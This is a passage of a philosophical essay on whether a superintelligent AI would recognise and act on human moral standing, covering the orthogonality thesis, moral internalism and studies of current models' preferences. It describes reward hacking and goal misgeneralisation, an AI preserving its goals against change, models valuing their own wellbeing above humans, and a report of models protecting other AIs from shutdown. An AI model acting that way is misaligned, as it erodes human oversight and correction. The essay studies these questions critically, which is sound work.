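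A machine could even hold a grievance against a bad maker. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, the creature promises to be mild and docile if Victor Frankenstein will do his part, but Victor has already abandoned him. One commenter on *Are We Their Chimps?* said that if he found proof of a Creator, he would declare the Creator incompetent and try to replace him with something better for humanity. The post's author hoped that a more enlightened being would be at peace with how things are.

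### Seeing humans as precursors

The author of *Are We Their Chimps?* doesn't rely on gratitude. The post predicts what an AI would come to feel, and its argument goes roughly like this:

1. A sufficiently capable AI with access to a very large body of knowledge will see that humans came before it and made it possible.
2. It will also share memories with humans, for example through conversations.
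3. So it will identify with humans, as humans to some extent identify with chimpanzees.
4. Intelligent systems tend to preserve themselves.
5. So it will preserve humans as well.

The author adds that this would not happen without human effort and that people would have to design the systems well.

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that lived several million years ago, so one commenter was wrong to write that humans developed from chimpanzees. Neanderthals were much more closely related to humans, but that may not have protected them. They are extinct, and Williams remarks that the gap between humans and other primates is so wide because other hominid species disappeared, "probably with our assistance".

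When a commenter pointed out that chimpanzees have few rights, the author brought up Jane Goodall, who campaigned for them for decades. The commenter doubted that intelligence explained her concern for chimpanzees, since top mathematicians don't consistently become conservationists. The author answered that humans have limited attention and must choose which values to prioritize, while a superintelligence could care about far more things at once.

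This answer is reasonable where the problem is neglect. Many people who buy products grown on cleared forest have never thought about the chimpanzees that lived there, and a mind with more attention might think of them. More attention doesn't help when interests conflict. Another commenter said that people would happily trade chimpanzees' well-being for other things they care about more. A logging company that knows every chimpanzee in a forest can still want the timber, and a superintelligence could know every human and still want the land.

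Identifying with humans is also a weak reason to expect that an AI would preserve them. One reader observed that humans identify with humans and want to survive, yet it is unclear whether they will act together to preserve humanity. Another thought that identification was neither necessary nor sufficient, and that developers should aim directly at making an AI care about humans. An AI that saw humans only as part of its history might also be content to preserve records of them without preserving humans themselves.

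The author compared strong identification to the bond between a mother and child, and considered the objection that some mothers kill their children. The author replied that such a mother either wasn't acting with real agency or had failed to take proper account of the child's life. But if every failure is taken to show that the bond or the mind was defective, the theory predicts only that an AI with the right kind of bond will be kind, not that a capable AI will be.

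Even if the prediction came true, it would explain why a particular machine was fond of humans, but not why humans have moral standing.

### Mothers and descendants

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, made the comparison with mothers famous. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He thought an AI that cared about humans in this way would not want to lose the instinct, because it would not want them to die. He admitted that he didn't know how to build such an AI.

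The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with this framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her worry is understandable, since mothers decide what their babies eat and where they sleep, and humans, unlike babies, might never outgrow that dependence. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more sympathetic, but he wanted to build in submission to humans as well as empathy. These could conflict, since a good mother doesn't let her toddler play with kitchen knives even if he insists.

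Evolution gave mothers their instincts over millions of years, and many mothers still neglect their children. Engineers would have to produce something more reliable in a mind very different from a mother's. If they succeeded, the AI would want humans to do well for their own sake, and humans could be much safer than with a machine that kept them only because they were useful. But a mother's love doesn't give her baby its moral standing, since an orphan whom nobody loves has just as much.

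Robin Hanson sees AIs as humanity's children rather than its mothers. He thinks people who insist on controlling every AI forever are treating AIs as barbarians, much as defenders of slavery claimed that freed slaves would kill everyone. In his view, humans are special because of their culture, which each generation adds to and passes on, and AIs receive this culture from humans as children do. AIs may need discipline while immature, but they could eventually join civilisation and be free.

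Critics reply that children don't become unimaginably more intelligent than their parents. People who care about the survival of humanity may also not be comforted by AI descendants that replace it. The comparison with slavery is a fair warning against assuming the worst of a group, but enslaved people had the same needs and feelings as those who held them, and nobody knows how similar an AI's motives would be to human ones.

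Hanson's argument, like Schwitzgebel and Garza's, is primarily about how humans should treat AI. It gives a superintelligence a reason to respect humans only if the inherited belief that humans matter is correct. Otherwise, cultural descent might lead the AI to treat humans well but would not give it a reason to. An AI that continued human culture could also drop the rule that humans come first, just as most people today have dropped some of their great-grandparents' moral rules.

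## Whether a superintelligence would act on human standing

An AI might drop the rule that humans come first and still know that humans matter. Even if humans do have moral standing, and a superintelligence could work this out at least as well as any philosopher, humans would not be safe unless it also cared. Many researchers think intelligence alone would not make it care.

### The orthogonality thesis

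Bostrom gave this view its usual form in 2012 and called it the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. Money isn't a final goal for most people, because they want it for what it can buy. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at finding ways to achieve goals, whatever they are. His imaginary paperclip maker is intelligent by this standard because it is extremely good at getting paperclips.

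Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis because he thinks it is false when taken literally. A machine that wanted to be less intelligent would not stay intelligent for long, and one that needed twenty years to check what its goal was would get very little done. Apart from such goals, he argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal.

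Armstrong starts with an ideal learner that receives a reward whenever it brings about what its designers specified. It would pursue paperclips as readily as a cure for cancer, because its method works for any measurable goal. No real computer could run this learner. But anyone who thinks an intelligent machine could not have a particular goal must also think that a whole society, with vast resources and a million years, would fail to build an efficient machine with that goal. Armstrong finds that claim extraordinary, and it is hard to disagree when the goal is as simple as making paperclips.

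The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible and leaves open which are likely. Almost any adult height can go with almost any shoe size, yet tall people tend to have big feet. Similarly, intelligent machines might usually turn out kind even if cruel ones were possible. Armstrong notes that the first advanced AIs will come from particular teams using particular methods and aiming at a narrow range of goals. For those teams, he says, the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals, so they have to work on the goals too.

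### Whether learning improves goals

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, but doubts that this would happen easily. He grants at most that intelligence and goals are largely independent. If they were completely independent in practice, he argues, education would only help people get what they already wanted, and it would be better to keep anyone with bad values ignorant. He thinks education has also improved what people want by widening their sympathies, and that it helped bring about the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women.

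Aaronson, who was working on AI safety at OpenAI when he wrote this, describes the Second World War as a huge test of the orthogonality thesis. He thinks that the more moral side won partly because it attracted the better scientists, and that most professors who supported the Nazis were second-rate.

The war is weak evidence for this. Many of the scientists on his list were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, and some, such as Lise Meitner and Hans Bethe, had lost posts in Germany because of the Nazis. They had reason to oppose Hitler whether or not their intelligence gave them any moral insight. Armstrong's own list also includes two committed Nazis, the Nobel Prize winner Philipp Lenard and the gifted mathematician Oswald Teichmüller.

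The argument from education is better, but education may improve people's goals only because they already have some sympathy. Someone who reads a memoir by a former slave can be horrified because she knows what it is to be hurt and dislikes seeing others hurt. A machine without that sympathy could read every such memoir and learn mainly how humans react to cruelty.

Aaronson also doubts that powerful AIs will each have one fixed goal. He points out that people can describe ChatGPT as trying to be helpful, trying to predict the next piece of text, both, or neither. An AI with several goals would have to weigh them against one another, so thinking might change what it did. If the pursuit of wisdom were among its goals, Aaronson expects it would not kill people for the iron in their blood. Developers would still have to make sure it had this goal.

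A more ambitious argument, made by some moral realists, is that a superintelligence would discover moral truths, if there are any, as it discovers mathematical ones, and would see that paperclips aren't worth a single human life. They can use an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which a man cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational, and realists might infer that a sufficiently intelligent being would not have it.

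But the man has no false beliefs. He knows that the agony will be his and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. If his mistake is neither factual nor logical, learning more facts or reasoning more carefully won't necessarily correct it. A realist can call him irrational for not caring about something he has reason to care about. But intelligence in Bostrom's sense doesn't include caring about the right things, so the paperclip maker could be very intelligent and still be irrational in Parfit's sense.

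### Two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that people who warn of human extinction use the word "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct the usual argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

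Müller and Cannon think each premise is true, but of a different kind of intelligence. Premise 1 is true of *general intelligence*, which is like human intelligence but greater, and includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Premise 2 is true of *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find good ways to reach a goal that someone else has set. If "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

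Müller and Cannon give the example of an improved version of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. To be a danger, this system would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. It would also have to never realise that stabbing people hurts them, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why it would have the first kind of thought but not the second.

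This is a good objection to anyone who imagines a machine too narrow-minded to think about ethics. But a defender of the argument can grant that the machine is able to have every thought on the list and say that some of them don't motivate it. It could understand as well as a surgeon does that stabbing people hurts them, and care about their pain only when it affects the game.

Müller and Cannon consider the reply that a superintelligent AI could have moral insight without moral motivation, which they compare to weakness of will. They say that anyone who uses this reply must explain how that is possible, and they ask whether a superintelligent AI without motivation would be dangerous at all. An AI with no motives might well be harmless, but the reply requires only that it lack moral motives. The improved AlphaGo would still have the goal of winning.

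Müller and Cannon do not conclude that AI is safe, because a highly capable instrumental system could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. A machine that reflected on ethics would not necessarily favour humans either. They think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate that position.

### Dung's reply about moral reasoning

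The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), agrees that a superintelligence would probably be excellent at moral reasoning. It might give better answers than anyone else about what it ought to do, and write better ethics papers. He argues that this is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because the thesis separates intelligence only from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A machine whose only final goal was to make paperclips could know exactly what morality required and have no motive to do it.

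Such a machine could presumably reconsider its goal, as Müller and Cannon say humans can, but it would have to decide whether to do so based on what it already wanted. If it came to care about people, it would make fewer paperclips, which is a bad result by its present standard. Dung, in a short summary also titled *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, compares this to a footballer who wants his team to win. He has a reason not to let that goal change, because he might then join the other side. Dung allows for rare exceptions, such as when somebody powerful offers to make a great many paperclips if the machine changes its goal.

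One could object that humans often revise their final goals. People lose their faith or give up careers they had lived for, without first checking whether the change serves their old goals. Dung replies that humans' final goals may be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up after reflection. He also suggests that humans and AIs may differ, because training may fix an AI's goals independently of its reasoning.

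His first answer is doubtful. Hunger strikers have starved themselves to death for a political cause. They were still hungry, but they evidently wanted something else more, and it wasn't another biological drive. The second answer is more plausible, but it depends on how people build the AI.

Dung also discusses Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to moral features of a situation may be bound up with learning to respond to its other features. Railton points to psychopaths, who seem to have cognitive as well as moral deficits. If he is right, engineers might find it hard to build a very capable system without making it morally sensitive. Dung replies that moral ability does not bring moral motivation with it. This reply works if Railton means only that a capable system would notice when someone was in pain. If he means that it would also tend to care, whether he is right depends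 on how minds develop, and distinguishing ability from motivation doesn't settle that. Dung says that critics of the orthogonality thesis need to show that some abilities are impossible to have or learn without particular goals. Railton's hypothesis could perhaps be developed into an argument of that kind.

### Whether moral judgements must motivate

*Moral internalism* is the view that there is a necessary link between judging that you ought to do something and being motivated to do it. Internalists think it would be odd to say "I really ought to help her" and feel no inclination whatever to help. *Externalists* think that someone could sincerely say this. Olle Häggström has used internalism to construct an argument that a superintelligence must be moral, which Dung sets out. In steps:

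1. There are objective moral truths.
2. It is possible to know them.
3. So a superintelligence would know them.
4. Necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it.
5. So a superintelligence would be motivated to do what it morally ought to do.

If humans have moral standing, this argument is very good news for them, and its premises have respectable support. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, while about 41% favoured internalism and 45% externalism. If realism and internalism were unrelated, roughly 27% of them would hold both views. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true share is probably smaller.

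Many internalists hold only a weaker version of step 4. They think moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal, or practically rational, and that other motives can defeat the moral one. A superintelligence might not be psychologically normal, or its motive to spare humans might be much weaker than its motive to make paperclips. Dung nevertheless assumes, for the sake of argument, that the strong version is true.

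His reply relies on *amoralists*, people who understand morality very well but are completely unmoved by it. An amoralist might teach ethics and give her friends sound advice without feeling any need to follow it herself. Some psychopaths may be like this. Strong internalists accept that such people exist, but deny that an amoralist who says "I ought to keep my promise" is making a genuine moral judgement. Hare, for example, thought that people sometimes use "ought" in an "inverted commas" sense, to report what others would call a duty.

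Step 4 is therefore a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about what happens to a mind when it learns enough ethics. Suppose a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. A strong internalist can accept that this is possible and say that the machine never sincerely judged that killing was wrong, but, as Dung remarks, that is no comfort.

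On the internalist's account, the amoralist's moral judgements aren't genuine because they don't motivate her. She may already be very intelligent, and making her more intelligent would not change this. So a critic could not show that a superintelligence would make genuine moral judgements just by arguing that it would be better than humans at everything else.

If strong internalism is true, whether a superintelligence recognises human standing is more closely tied to whether it acts on that standing. A machine that wrote a flawless proof that humans matter, but felt no inclination to spare them, would not have sincerely judged that it ought to spare them. Externalists would say that it had made this judgment and didn't care, but on either view the machine would not spare the humans.

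### Where an AI's goals come from

Dung also gives a positive reason to expect orthogonality in AI. Developers train many of the most advanced systems by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries things, a formula called the reward function scores the results, and the system learns to get higher scores. It can become excellent at this for almost any reward function, whether or not the score measures anything worthwhile. In 2016, for example, OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there without finishing the race.

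Dung admits that this may not generalise. A boat game requires only a narrow skill, and it is an open question whether a system could learn a wide range of complex real-world tasks from just any reward function. If only certain rewards can produce such broad ability, then ability constrains goals to some extent. Systems that learn in other ways may not have goals in the relevant sense.

He also treats the reward function as if it determined the final goal, which it may not. In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues rewarded a program for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. It could still get through the level but had evidently learned the wrong goal. This supports Dung's view that skill and goals can vary independently, but it makes the problem harder for developers,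 who could reward a system for protecting humans and still end up with one that had a different goal.

### People who accept that chimpanzees matter

Humans often believe that a being matters but do little about it. Many people would agree that chimpanzees matter for their own sake, but few of them donate to a sanctuary or check whether the products they buy came from cleared forest. Their inaction might look the same whether it came from weak will, competing interests or not really believing that chimpanzees matter.

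Someone is weak-willed if she thinks she ought to give $10 a month to a chimpanzee sanctuary, means to do it, and keeps putting it off. She feels guilty, and an automatic payment would solve the problem. A farmer who clears forest to feed his children may sincerely regret what happens to the chimpanzees, but he isn't weak-willed, because he thinks his children come first. He would stop if he had another way to earn a living. A third person tells a pollster that chimpanzees matter, because that seems the decent thing to say, but she doesn't really believe it and so feels no guilt.

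Competing interests explain the record of chimpanzee protection fairly well, since laboratories gave up most of their chimpanzees when few researchers still wanted them. But the record would look similar if people thought chimpanzees mattered only slightly. Someone with that view will protect chimpanzees when it requires little sacrifice and abandon them when it requires a lot, and so will someone who thinks they matter a good deal but has pressing needs of her own. To tell the two apart, we would need a case where one would make a sacrifice and the other wouldn't.

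A superintelligence would probably have little weakness of will. Humans break their resolutions because they are tired, tempted or distracted, and a system that often did the same would not be very good at achieving its goals. If a superintelligence adopted the goal of protecting humans, it might protect them far more dependably than people protect chimpanzees.

A superintelligence could easily have interests that compete with ours, however. Energy and raw materials are useful for almost any goal, so machines with very different final goals might all have a use for the land that humans live on. Researchers call this *instrumental convergence*. A superintelligence with a limited goal might give up little by leaving humans alone, as a rich country gives up little by setting aside land for national parks. One with the goal of making ever more paperclips would always need more energy and raw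 materials.

It is harder to predict whether a superintelligence would believe that humans matter much. People who profit from using animals have a motive to think that the animals feel little, and a superintelligence might be less prone to this kind of self-deception because it reasons better. But it might also conclude, without deceiving itself, that humans matter only slightly.

Dung's paperclip maker has none of these problems. It believes that humans matter, it isn't weak, and it doesn't have to weigh their interests against its own, because human interests don't affect its decisions. Few people are this indifferent to chimpanzees. Even those who do nothing for them would usually rather they didn't suffer, and this mild sympathy has helped to fund sanctuaries. A superintelligence with the same sympathy might spare humans whenever that required little sacrifice, but one with no sympathy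 would have no reason to spare them, however small the sacrifice, unless they were useful to it.

### What people expect of intelligent machines

People tend to assume that an intelligent machine will also be moral. Myers and Everett tested this in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, with nine preregistered studies and 3,895 participants. In one, 695 people in Britain read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. Some read that experts had rated Tom's or OmegaAI's intelligence as extremely high or very low, and read nothing about morals. On average, they expected Tom or the AI to be more moral when the intelligence rating was high.

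Participants might have meant only that a more intelligent agent understands moral rules better, which would be reasonable. Myers and Everett therefore asked separately about *moral competence*, such as knowing what people consider wrong, and *moral motivation*, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm. They also told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent had, which is close to Bostrom's definition.

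In one study that used these measures, 362 people rated Tom or OmegaAI before and after reading that a breakthrough had made him or it far more intelligent. Ratings of moral competence rose by about 2.4 points on a seven-point scale. Ratings of moral motivation rose less, by about one standard deviation for the AI and half a standard deviation for Tom. Many participants evidently expected an AI that got better at achieving its goals to have more moral goals too.

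In the study with 695 people, describing Tom as intelligent made him seem less dangerous, but describing the AI as intelligent did not change how dangerous it seemed. Myers and Everett suggest that people trust an intelligent AI's morals more but also fear its abilities more, and that the two effects may cancel out.

These results are evidence about people and can't show whether the participants were right. Myers and Everett say that more capable models currently tend to match human moral intuitions better. They attribute this largely to companies training models to behave well. Someone who attributes the match to intelligence may be roughly right about today's systems but badly wrong about a more intelligent one whose makers skipped that training.

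### How present models weigh human lives

Researchers have also tested what current AI models prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they would prefer, requiring the answer "A" or "B". They asked each question several times and in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first. They then gave each outcome a score, choosing the scores that best predicted the models' answers. The larger models were fairly consistent. In fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes, they preferred the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

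To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people in each outcome and fitted a curve of the form

*U* = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*,

where *U* is the score, *N* is the number of people, and *a* and *b* depend on who the people are. Suppose *a* is 1 for both Japanese and American people, while *b* is 2.3 for Japanese people and 0 for Americans. One Japanese life then scores 2.3. Since ln(10) is about 2.3, ten American lives have the same score, so the exchange rate is ten to one. That is roughly the rate the researchers reported for GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. They also reported that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans.

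If GPT-4o really had these priorities and acted on them, humans would have reason to worry. But the logarithmic curve is a reason for caution about reading the scores as priorities, because going from one life saved to two adds as much to the score as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Nobody who valued each person for their own sake would count lives this way. The scores may reflect how striking an outcome sounds more than how much GPT-4o values the people in it.

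The ban on neutral answers also affected the results. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison between countries with GPT-4o, using the same 11 countries. When the model had to favour one side, it again ranked some nationalities above others. When it could answer "No preference", it did so for every pair. This doesn't prove that the model is impartial, since a person who claims to have no preference between tea and coffee may nearly always pick tea. But it suggests that a forced choice can make a slight leaning look like a willingness to sacrifice ten people for one. The retest covered only nationality, so it didn't test whether GPT-4o puts itself or other AIs above humans.

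The results also depended on wording. The original question did not specify that the people in the rejected option would die. When a later rerun added this, GPT-4o's rate fell from about six American lives for each Japanese life to fewer than two. The claim about the model's own wellbeing has a similar problem, because the question referred to the model only as "you". GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, valued extra years of healthy life for "you" much more highly than it did when a note explained that "you" meant an AI assistant, so it may have been answering partly as a human would.

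Models' answers to other moral questions are just as sensitive to phrasing. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) asked OpenAI models about dilemmas such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. Its four versions of the question were all meant to draw out the same moral leaning, but changes in wording shifted the answers by 69 to 100 percentage points.

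A model's answers also may not predict what it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) first worked out which outcomes each model preferred, using the same kind of scoring as Mazeika and colleagues. It then gave the models competition tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their entry won. A person might try harder if she valued that outcome. The paper reports a gap between the models' preferences and their behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which studies the tasks models choose instead of the outcomes they say they prefer, cites similar findings from 2026, including a study in which models gave nearly identical accounts of their values but often behaved differently from what they had said.

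In 2025 Walter Laurito and colleagues tested whether AI models favour descriptions written by AI. They asked models to choose between two products, scientific papers or films, one described by a human and the other by an AI. The models tended to pick the one the AI had described, and did so more often than a small group of human judges. People could lose jobs or sales if companies let AI systems make such choices. But a preference for a familiar style of writing does not show that a model values AIs more than humans. In 2026 Yujin Potter and colleagues reported that some leading models acted to protect other AI models from being shut down.

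How AI models treat animals is closer to the chimpanzee case. In 2025 Monika Jotautaitė, Lucius Caviola and colleagues found that models would save one human over several animals more often than people would. But when a human and an animal had equal mental capacities, the models showed no preference for the human, and when the animal was more capable, they tended to favour it. Most of Caviola's human participants had put the human first even when a chimpanzee was more capable. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggested that models may weigh mental capacity instead of species. A superintelligence that ranked beings as these models seem to would save a more capable machine ahead of a person.

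There is little reason to assume that a superintelligence would act on human standing. Current models learned from human writing, and companies then trained them to give acceptable answers. A superintelligence might learn differently or revise what it had learned. Mazeika and colleagues did find that larger models disliked the prospect of having their strongest preferences reversed, as Dung would expect of a system with stable goals. But they stressed that this did not show models actively resisting such changes. They also retrained a model to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even in situations the training had not covered.

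The retraining changed the model's answers without giving it any new argument about politics. Developers could presumably train a model in much the same way to put humans first or last. In either case, the model would not have reached a conclusion about whether humans matter, and its answers would not be evidence of humans' moral status.
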